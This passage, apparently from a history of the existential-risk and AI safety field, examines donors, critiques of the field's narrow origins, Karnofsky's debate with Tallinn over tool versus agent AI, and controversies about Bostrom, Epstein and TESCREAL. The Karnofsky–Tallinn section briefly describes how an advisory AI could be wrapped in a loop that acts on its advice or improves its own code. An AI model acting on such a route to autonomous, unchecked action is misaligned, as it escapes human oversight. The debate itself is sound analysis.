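CSER's research suggests that donors did not always choose the subjects. Tallinn, who provided the centre's first money, regarded AI as the main danger, but the centre took a broad view of risk from early on. Its researchers have worked on pandemics, climate change, ecological damage and volcanic eruptions as well as AI. Bostrom had left supervolcanoes and the loss of biodiversity off his 2002 list of sudden threats to human survival because he thought them too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster.

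CSER's other leaders help explain the difference. Rees had written about many kinds of catastrophe, and Partha Dasgupta, who would help lead the centre's joint European bid with FHI, was an expert on the economics of nature. Tallinn also liked to fund people who disagreed about how things might go wrong, so the centre's breadth doesn't show that he failed to get what he wanted.

### Did a narrow group define the field?

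In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER argued that the study of existential risk had inherited the values of a small and unrepresentative group. They called the field's most influential framework the "techno-utopian approach". It combined transhumanism, longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) and the idea that a future containing more happy lives is better.

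Cremer and Kemp objected that the framework mixed up the question of how humanity might die out with the question of which futures are worth having. They also argued that its definitions were ambiguous, that it neglected established methods of risk assessment, and that it could be used to justify dangerous measures. They wanted researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics, recruit a wider range of people and give the public more say over policy.

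Bostrom's 2002 paper supports much of this criticism. One of its four categories of existential risk, the "crunch", covers futures in which humanity survives but can never become "posthuman", which Bostrom used to mean a society of people with greatly enhanced minds, bodies and lifespans. Under this definition, another million years of peace and comfort without such technology would be an existential disaster, though most people would hardly call it a disaster at all. Bostrom also argued that a state or coalition might have to use force against a country that developed dangerous nanotechnology and refused regulation.

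It is less clear that the definition controlled later research. Someone can study engineered viruses without having a view on posthumanity. When Bostrom wanted help from outside specialists, he and Ćirković called their book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a term that carries no assumption about posthumanity. As Cremer and Kemp argued, a narrow group created the field's main concept, but CSER's research suggests that people could use it without accepting all of its inventor's beliefs.

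Cremer and Kemp also described how colleagues reacted to their draft. Some replied that the field was already intellectually diverse, that there was no techno-utopian approach, or that any such approach wasn't dominant. Others privately feared that criticizing leading figures would lose them funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy. These accounts are second-hand and don't show that any donor punished a critic. But if researchers expected criticism to lose them funding, donors could have narrowed the debate without doing anything, and the order of grants and publications wouldn't show this.

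Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined a later and much larger community, AI safety, in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a community's habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. They analysed the field's online forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its research, and its prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk had supplied the field's foundations, and that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. For example, a newcomer might learn the main arguments on a forum, get career advice from people who accepted them, and then compete for a prize by developing them further.

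LessWrong was working in much this way for the Singularity Institute by 2009, so the mechanism is credible. The study does not show how unusual it is, because it does not compare the field with any other. Physicists also learn from people who already accept the main theories, and they compete for prizes that other physicists judge. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further than the study and trace the same tradition back to eugenics.

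Close connections don't necessarily narrow research. Ma and colleagues found that the British universities that spent the most years in the tightly linked core of engineering and physical science worked in more areas. FHI is only loosely comparable, since it had a handful of people in one building, while a large university has many departments.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured how separate AI safety has remained from AI ethics, a neighbouring field that has long concentrated on injustice and on harms that AI already causes. They collected 3,555 papers, almost equally divided between the two fields. They took the ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an earlier collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

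They then had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each available paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it discussed the other field, and again on how well it combined the concerns of both. They classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other side. Attacks were more common among the ethics papers, while attempts to connect the fields were more common among the safety papers.

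The 95.4% figure is weaker evidence of a closed community than it seems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. An engineer who writes about a fairer lending algorithm has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. Most papers on heart disease probably don't mention cancer either, so we would need to measure other neighbouring fields the same way before calling 95.4% high.

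Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two fields share important concerns, including transparency and inadequate governance. This gives some reason to doubt that AI safety's origins have cut it off from other people's problems. They did not try to explain the separation between the fields by who knew or funded whom. They write that this would take fieldwork by sociologists and anthropologists, who could ask researchers why they chose their subjects.

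## How did the connections help and harm reputations?

The Singularity Institute had a self-taught founder, few academic publications and no university behind it, so it got most of its early credibility from more credible people and institutions. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser (2012), wrote that FHI could bring credibility to the whole subject because it was part of Oxford, while his own institute was freer to do research that most academics would find weird. He quoted Bostrom, who saw "an advantage to having one academic platform and one outside academia". Bostrom thought a university institute could more easily attract young researchers and get the attention of policymakers and journalists, while the Singularity Institute could more easily hire people with unusual backgrounds.

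### How the credit travelled

The connections helped reputations most directly through joint publications. When Yudkowsky wrote a chapter with Bostrom, or for a book that Bostrom edited for Oxford University Press, readers found his ideas where they expected scholarship. Hiring had a similar effect. According to Muehlhauser, Daniel Dewey was a research associate of the Singularity Institute when FHI hired him, so the appointment also reflected well on the institute.

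In May 2011, Tallinn, a donor to the institute, passed on praise for its founder, Yudkowsky, to the charity evaluator GiveWell. The praise came from Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn described as Google's lead developer of general AI. At FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford, Looks had urged AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right", according to the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together. The connection to Google and Oxford made the remark impressive, though neither had endorsed Yudkowsky or the institute.

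The Singularity Summit had the same weakness. In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell told the institute's staff that many impressive people were "loosely connected" with them, for instance as Summit speakers, but that few explicitly endorsed their mission or their ability to carry it out, according to the notes in Karnofsky (2011). He was himself an example, since he had written in a post for GiveWell (2010) that he would attend that year's Summit and encouraged readers to go, but told them that he did not consider the institute a strong place to give.

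The advisory board was even weaker evidence. Muehlhauser recalled in 2012 that when he took over the institute and phoned its advisers, most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice before.

The best outside recognition came from the leading AI textbook. Muehlhauser pointed out that its latest edition spent several pages on AI risk and Friendly AI and discussed Yudkowsky's work, but did not cover the much larger academic field of machine ethics. One of its two authors, Peter Norvig of Google, had spoken at the 2007 Summit, so he had some prior connection to these organizations. Still, textbook authors stake their reputations on what they include, which conference speakers mostly don't do.

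### Why friends' endorsements count for less

Suppose an outsider thinks an institute's argument has a 20% chance of being sound (odds of 1 to 4). Suppose also that an expert who studies the argument will endorse it 60% of the time if it is sound and 20% of the time if it isn't. One endorsement then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3.

Endorsements from three experts who judge separately multiply the odds that an argument is sound by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If the second and third experts simply repeat the first, the three endorsements multiply the odds by only 3. Suppose instead that each of the later two has a 50% chance of repeating the first expert's verdict and otherwise judges alone. After a first endorsement, each will endorse a sound argument 80% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and an unsound one 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Three endorsements then multiply the odds by 3 × (0.8/0.6)²,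 or about 5.3.

| How the three endorsers judge | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 27 | 87% |
| Later two repeat the first half the time | 5.3 | 57% |
| Later two always repeat the first | 3 | 43% |

These numbers are invented, but any similar numbers would give the same ranking. The discount applies even if everyone is honest, because three friends who learned an argument from the same essay and discussed it with one another may all have missed the same mistake in it.

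Silence is harder to interpret because an outsider can't tell from it whether experts studied the argument and declined to endorse it or never looked at it. In this example, each expert who studies the argument and declines to endorse it halves the odds (0.4/0.8), so ten would cut them to about a thousandth of their earlier value, while ten who never looked would leave them unchanged.

### Karnofsky questions Tallinn

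People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute. When Karnofsky raised the institute's shortage of endorsements in February 2011, its staff named Thiel and Tallinn as probably their two biggest supporters. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and hadn't found one. Karnofsky hadn't known about Tallinn, and said that talking to him might help change his own mind.

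They spoke by phone on 10 May, joined by Dario Amodei. Tallinn admitted that he knew little about the institute's research output. He thought its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place. He put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared the search for a solution to the search for a cure for a terminal disease. As a lifelong programmer, he vouched that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems.

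Amodei, whose AI company Tallinn later backed, was more sceptical. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei answered that this assumed too much knowledge of the situation. He said there might be no bomb, or the actions people associated with defusing it might set it off. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what happened.

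The argument continued by email until 24 June and came to focus on one design. Karnofsky imagined a very intelligent program that worked like Google Maps. It would predict the results of every possible action, score them, and show the user the best one, but it would never act. He thought that if people built AI this way, they would have little use for a theory of Friendliness for machines that act.

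Tallinn replied that such a program would be unstable, because anyone could add a simple loop that asked it what to do and then did it. For example, the loop could ask which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. He added that developers would be tempted to ask the program how to improve its own code. Karnofsky thought most people would see the danger and hold back. He agreed that a greedy or malicious owner would be dangerous, but thought such an owner wouldn't use Friendliness research anyway.

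Tallinn eventually restated Karnofsky's position as three claims that all had to be true: the first general AI would be a program of this kind, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to build a different kind. Tallinn gave this combination less than a 10% chance based on the number of claims alone, and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his view but was close enough.

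The exchange shows that Tallinn's endorsement was only partly independent of the institute. He told Karnofsky that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. Partway through, he hoped to put Karnofsky's arguments to Bostrom the following week, and his next long email used a classification of AI systems from Bostrom's unpublished book. But he also worked out his own replies, drawing on his experience of how software teams behave. His support therefore counted for more than a repetition of the institute's opinion but less than the judgment of someone with no ties to it, as in the middle row of the table.

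Karnofsky wasn't persuaded. He said he would change his mind if somebody won the argument itself, or if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I".

### The critique of May 2012

A year later, Karnofsky explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend the institute. He expected even a carefully checked Friendly AI to end in disaster more than 90% of the time, because its designers would be relying entirely on a complex theory they could not test first. He repeated the case for AI as a "tool" that only gives advice, and complained that the institute simply assumed future AI would be an "agent" that acts. He also thought the world would probably change so much before general AI arrived that theory developed now would be irrelevant by then.

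Karnofsky then argued that the institute's claims had such enormous implications that it should have been able to win more impressive supporters if it had argued them well. People had pointed him to Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he had seen no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views. After watching both speak at Summits, he suspected that they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fitted badly with the view that general AI would be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky guessed that they might support the institute because they liked the Summit or ambitious technology.

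Thiel's later conduct is consistent with that guess. In lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in 2025, which The Washington Post reported from recordings, he described a modern Antichrist as somebody who wants to stop science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. But the group Thiel funded in 2006 still meant to build advanced AI, and by the time of the lectures Yudkowsky was calling for a worldwide halt to it. We therefore can't infer from the attack what Thiel believed when he gave the money.

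Karnofsky also criticized the 2009 theft and the staff's belief in their own superior rationality, for which he saw no evidence. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund and wait for a better organization.

He published this only on LessWrong, because he believed everyone interested would see it there. It became the site's most upvoted article up to that point, according to the Alignment Forum, a sister site for AI safety research. So the institute's own supporters, to their credit, gave its most thorough critic a warm reception. Publishing only there may also have limited the damage, since most readers already knew of the institute.

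Muehlhauser had read a draft and accepted many of the complaints. He agreed that the institute generally lacked impressive endorsements, despite three from celebrities on its new donation page, and said it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He reported that the institute had won judgments against two former employees over the theft and had so far recovered several thousand dollars. But he defended the institute's mission and argued that reforming the institute would be easier than starting again.

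Yudkowsky replied separately to the argument about tools. In Muehlhauser's summary, he argued that a tool could still cause havoc in ways its designers hadn't foreseen, so building a safe one would take the same specialists as building a safe agent. Yudkowsky also objected to the charge that the institute had neglected an obvious idea. Prominent AI researchers had proposed many different "obvious" solutions, and none of John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had chosen tool AI.

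The concessions helped the institute's reputation more than a flat denial could have. Karnofsky called Muehlhauser's response "a significant mark in SI's favor" and said he expected some improvement.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky announced his change of view in September 2016, by then running Open Philanthropy. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) presented the change as something that would affect Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his reasons.

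He wrote that his main mistake in 2012 had been to assume that an important subject must have a community of real experts somewhere, and that these experts had strong arguments against the institute but weren't bothering to state them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. He learned that many of their colleagues were uninterested in the institute's questions, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. He eventually concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

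The reception of *Superintelligence* in 2014 surprised Karnofsky most. He had skimmed the book before it came out and found its message very similar to what the institute, now MIRI, had been saying for years "without much success", though Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it won a lot of praise, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and the critics' arguments seemed weak to Karnofsky. None of the AI researchers he came across used his argument about tools and agents. Reports from the Future of Life Institute's conference in early 2015 settled the matter for him.

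Much the same argument came first from MIRI, a small charity, and then from Bostrom, an Oxford professor publishing with a university press. This is about as close as the history comes to an experiment on credibility. Bostrom's position probably helped, but the comparison is imperfect because his book was also better written than most of MIRI's work and appeared when machine learning was advancing quickly. Karnofsky says that growing excitement about reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding successful actions, made him think agents might be easier to build than tools.

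The new sources Karnofsky relied on weren't fully independent either. Russell was by then a CSER adviser, and people in the network had founded the organization that held the conference. Karnofsky also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI. He considered his changing social circle a real but relatively minor influence, though it is hard for anyone to judge this about themselves. The need to discount endorsements from friends matters less here, however, because he was mainly looking for good counterarguments, and a strong objection from a hostile computer scientist would have counted regardless of Bostrom's connections.

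Direct contact also helped by correcting Karnofsky's impression of the case for MIRI. Some of MIRI's supporters had told him that its goal was important enough to justify a donation even if the chance of success was infinitesimal. He rejected that reasoning, and once thought it was his main disagreement with them. He came to see that key staff at MIRI and FHI argued for much higher probabilities, often at least 1% or 10%. Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed whether a donor should care about existential risks in particular or global catastrophic risks in general, and Karnofsky favoured the wider category. He also thought MIRI had become better run. Open Philanthropy later made large grants to both institutes.

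### The transhumanist label

The connections also harmed reputations. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that AI risk reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion, and admitted that his institute had "concentrated some bad reputation which a new organization could launch without". CSER and FLI later launched without it. Researchers' fear of looking unserious shows that the harm extended to the whole subject, including people who did not know any transhumanists.

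But the transhumanist label didn't stop Oxford from giving Bostrom an institute seven years after he co-founded the WTA, or Martin Rees from writing the foreword to Bostrom's book. The label also faded over time. Astral Codex Ten says AI safety began as "the hobbyhorse of a few weird transhumanists" and grew into a respectable field with teams at leading companies and universities. Once those teams existed, a newcomer could work on AI safety without knowing about its transhumanist origins.

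### Bostrom's 1996 email

On 9 January 2023, Bostrom published a message he had sent to the Extropians list 26 years earlier, when he was a student in London. In it he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He explained in *Apology for an Old Email* that he had heard somebody was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material, and that he wanted to publish the worst of his own first. The message came from a discussion of offensive ways of communicating, and he had apologized on the list within 24 hours. He now called the message disgusting and wrote, "It does not accurately represent my views, then or now."

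The apology caused further trouble. Bostrom blamed unequal education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive ability. He also raised the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups, but said it wasn't his area and left it to others. He then asked himself whether he supported eugenics and answered, "No, not as the term is commonly understood", explaining that he favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening. Other academics called his answers evasive, and some readers wanted him to reject the email's central claim outright, which he didn't do.

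According to EdCentral's summary of the first press reports, Oxford condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and opened an investigation. That August, the investigators told Bostrom that they did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. These conclusions come from extracts that Bostrom posted on his web page, so the public has seen only the passages he chose.

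The damage quickly spread beyond Bostrom. The Daily Beast introduced him as the philosopher who had popularized the field of existential risk, so many readers presumably first learned of the field and the slur from the same story. Vice tied the email to longtermism and mentioned two of its best-known admirers, Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed two months earlier. Neither man had anything to do with the email. The Centre for Effective Altruism, founded by other Oxford philosophers, condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words", according to a news story that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*.

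Bostrom's prominence had helped these groups for years, but it also drew them into the news about his 1996 email. An obscure member of the Extropians list could have written the same words without harming any institute.

### Epstein's gifts

Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, gave money to Humanity+, formerly the WTA, and to its vice chairman, Ben Goertzel. Humanity+ has confirmed that it received $100,000 in 2018 from Gratitude America, an Epstein charity. It cites the donor schedule of its tax return, where the purpose is listed as research and education on AI. Humanity+ says that Epstein's name wasn't on the donation and that it knew nothing at the time of his "horrific alleged criminal activity". But Epstein had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution, so part of his record had been public for ten years.

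The New York Times reported an earlier gift of $20,000 to the association in 2011, and $100,000 to pay Goertzel's salary. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, quotes the report and records both sums as a single gift of $120,000 in 2011. That date may be wrong for the $100,000. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel writes that his largest gift from Epstein was $100,000 in 2001, which went to the University of New Mexico for a one-year fellowship. This could well be the salary the Times described.

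Goertzel puts Epstein's support for his work at about $360,000 over roughly 17 years. *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, an investigation by the South China Morning Post (Mycroft), found that Epstein had committed at least $113,000, which helped Goertzel obtain government grants. These totals probably overlap, so adding them would overstate Epstein's support.

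Some of the money supported OpenCog, which the Singularity Institute had helped to start. A careless reader could easily use that link to implicate everyone who had ever worked with Goertzel, or use the WTA's name to implicate its founders. Bostrom and Hughes had left the WTA's board before either of the reported gifts to it, so their earlier roles there don't make them responsible for those donations.

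### Gebru and Torres

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres think the connections reveal a more serious problem than embarrassing associations. In a 2024 article in the journal First Monday, they argued that a single ideology, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, drives much of the effort to build general AI. They called it TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superintelligence and want to steer its arrival, and cosmists hope that humans will merge with technology and spread through space. The Rationalists are the community around LessWrong.

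They trace transhumanism to eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. They also point to shared members and donors. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel each belonged to several of the seven movements, and donors such as Tallinn and Thiel supported both the movements and AI companies. Finally, they see eugenic attitudes in newer writing, especially in the habit of ranking people by intelligence.

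Torres had made part of this case a year earlier in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, which described how Torres came across Bostrom's email and argued that the ideology "gets its fuel, in part, from scientific racism". Critics also cite Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which discussed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that humanity will become less intelligent because less intelligent people have more children. The passage shows that he took a traditional eugenic worry seriously enough to include it. But he also noted that IQ scores had been rising, and concluded that human evolution was too slow for the problem to matter before other changes made it irrelevant.

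Shared membership is weaker evidence of a shared ideology than it looks, because these people disagreed about so much. Hughes's politics were far from the early Extropians' libertarianism, and Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about building AI even while they worked at the same institute. Thiel paid for Yudkowsky's work and later cited him as an example of the Antichrist. If all of them share an ideology, it must be a very general one, perhaps little more than the belief that technology could change humanity profoundly.

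An idea's origin also doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", helped invent correlation and regression, statistical methods that researchers now use to measure racial discrimination. Similarly, whether a superintelligent machine would be hard to control doesn't depend on what Huxley believed or what Bostrom wrote as a student.

Intellectual ancestry can still be a good reason to look for inherited prejudice, and Gebru and Torres say they find it in current AI systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power. Researchers can test that claim by studying the systems and the decisions of the companies that build them. Gebru and Torres's main practical objection, which doesn't depend on history, is that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but nobody can properly test the safety of a machine that is supposed to do everything.
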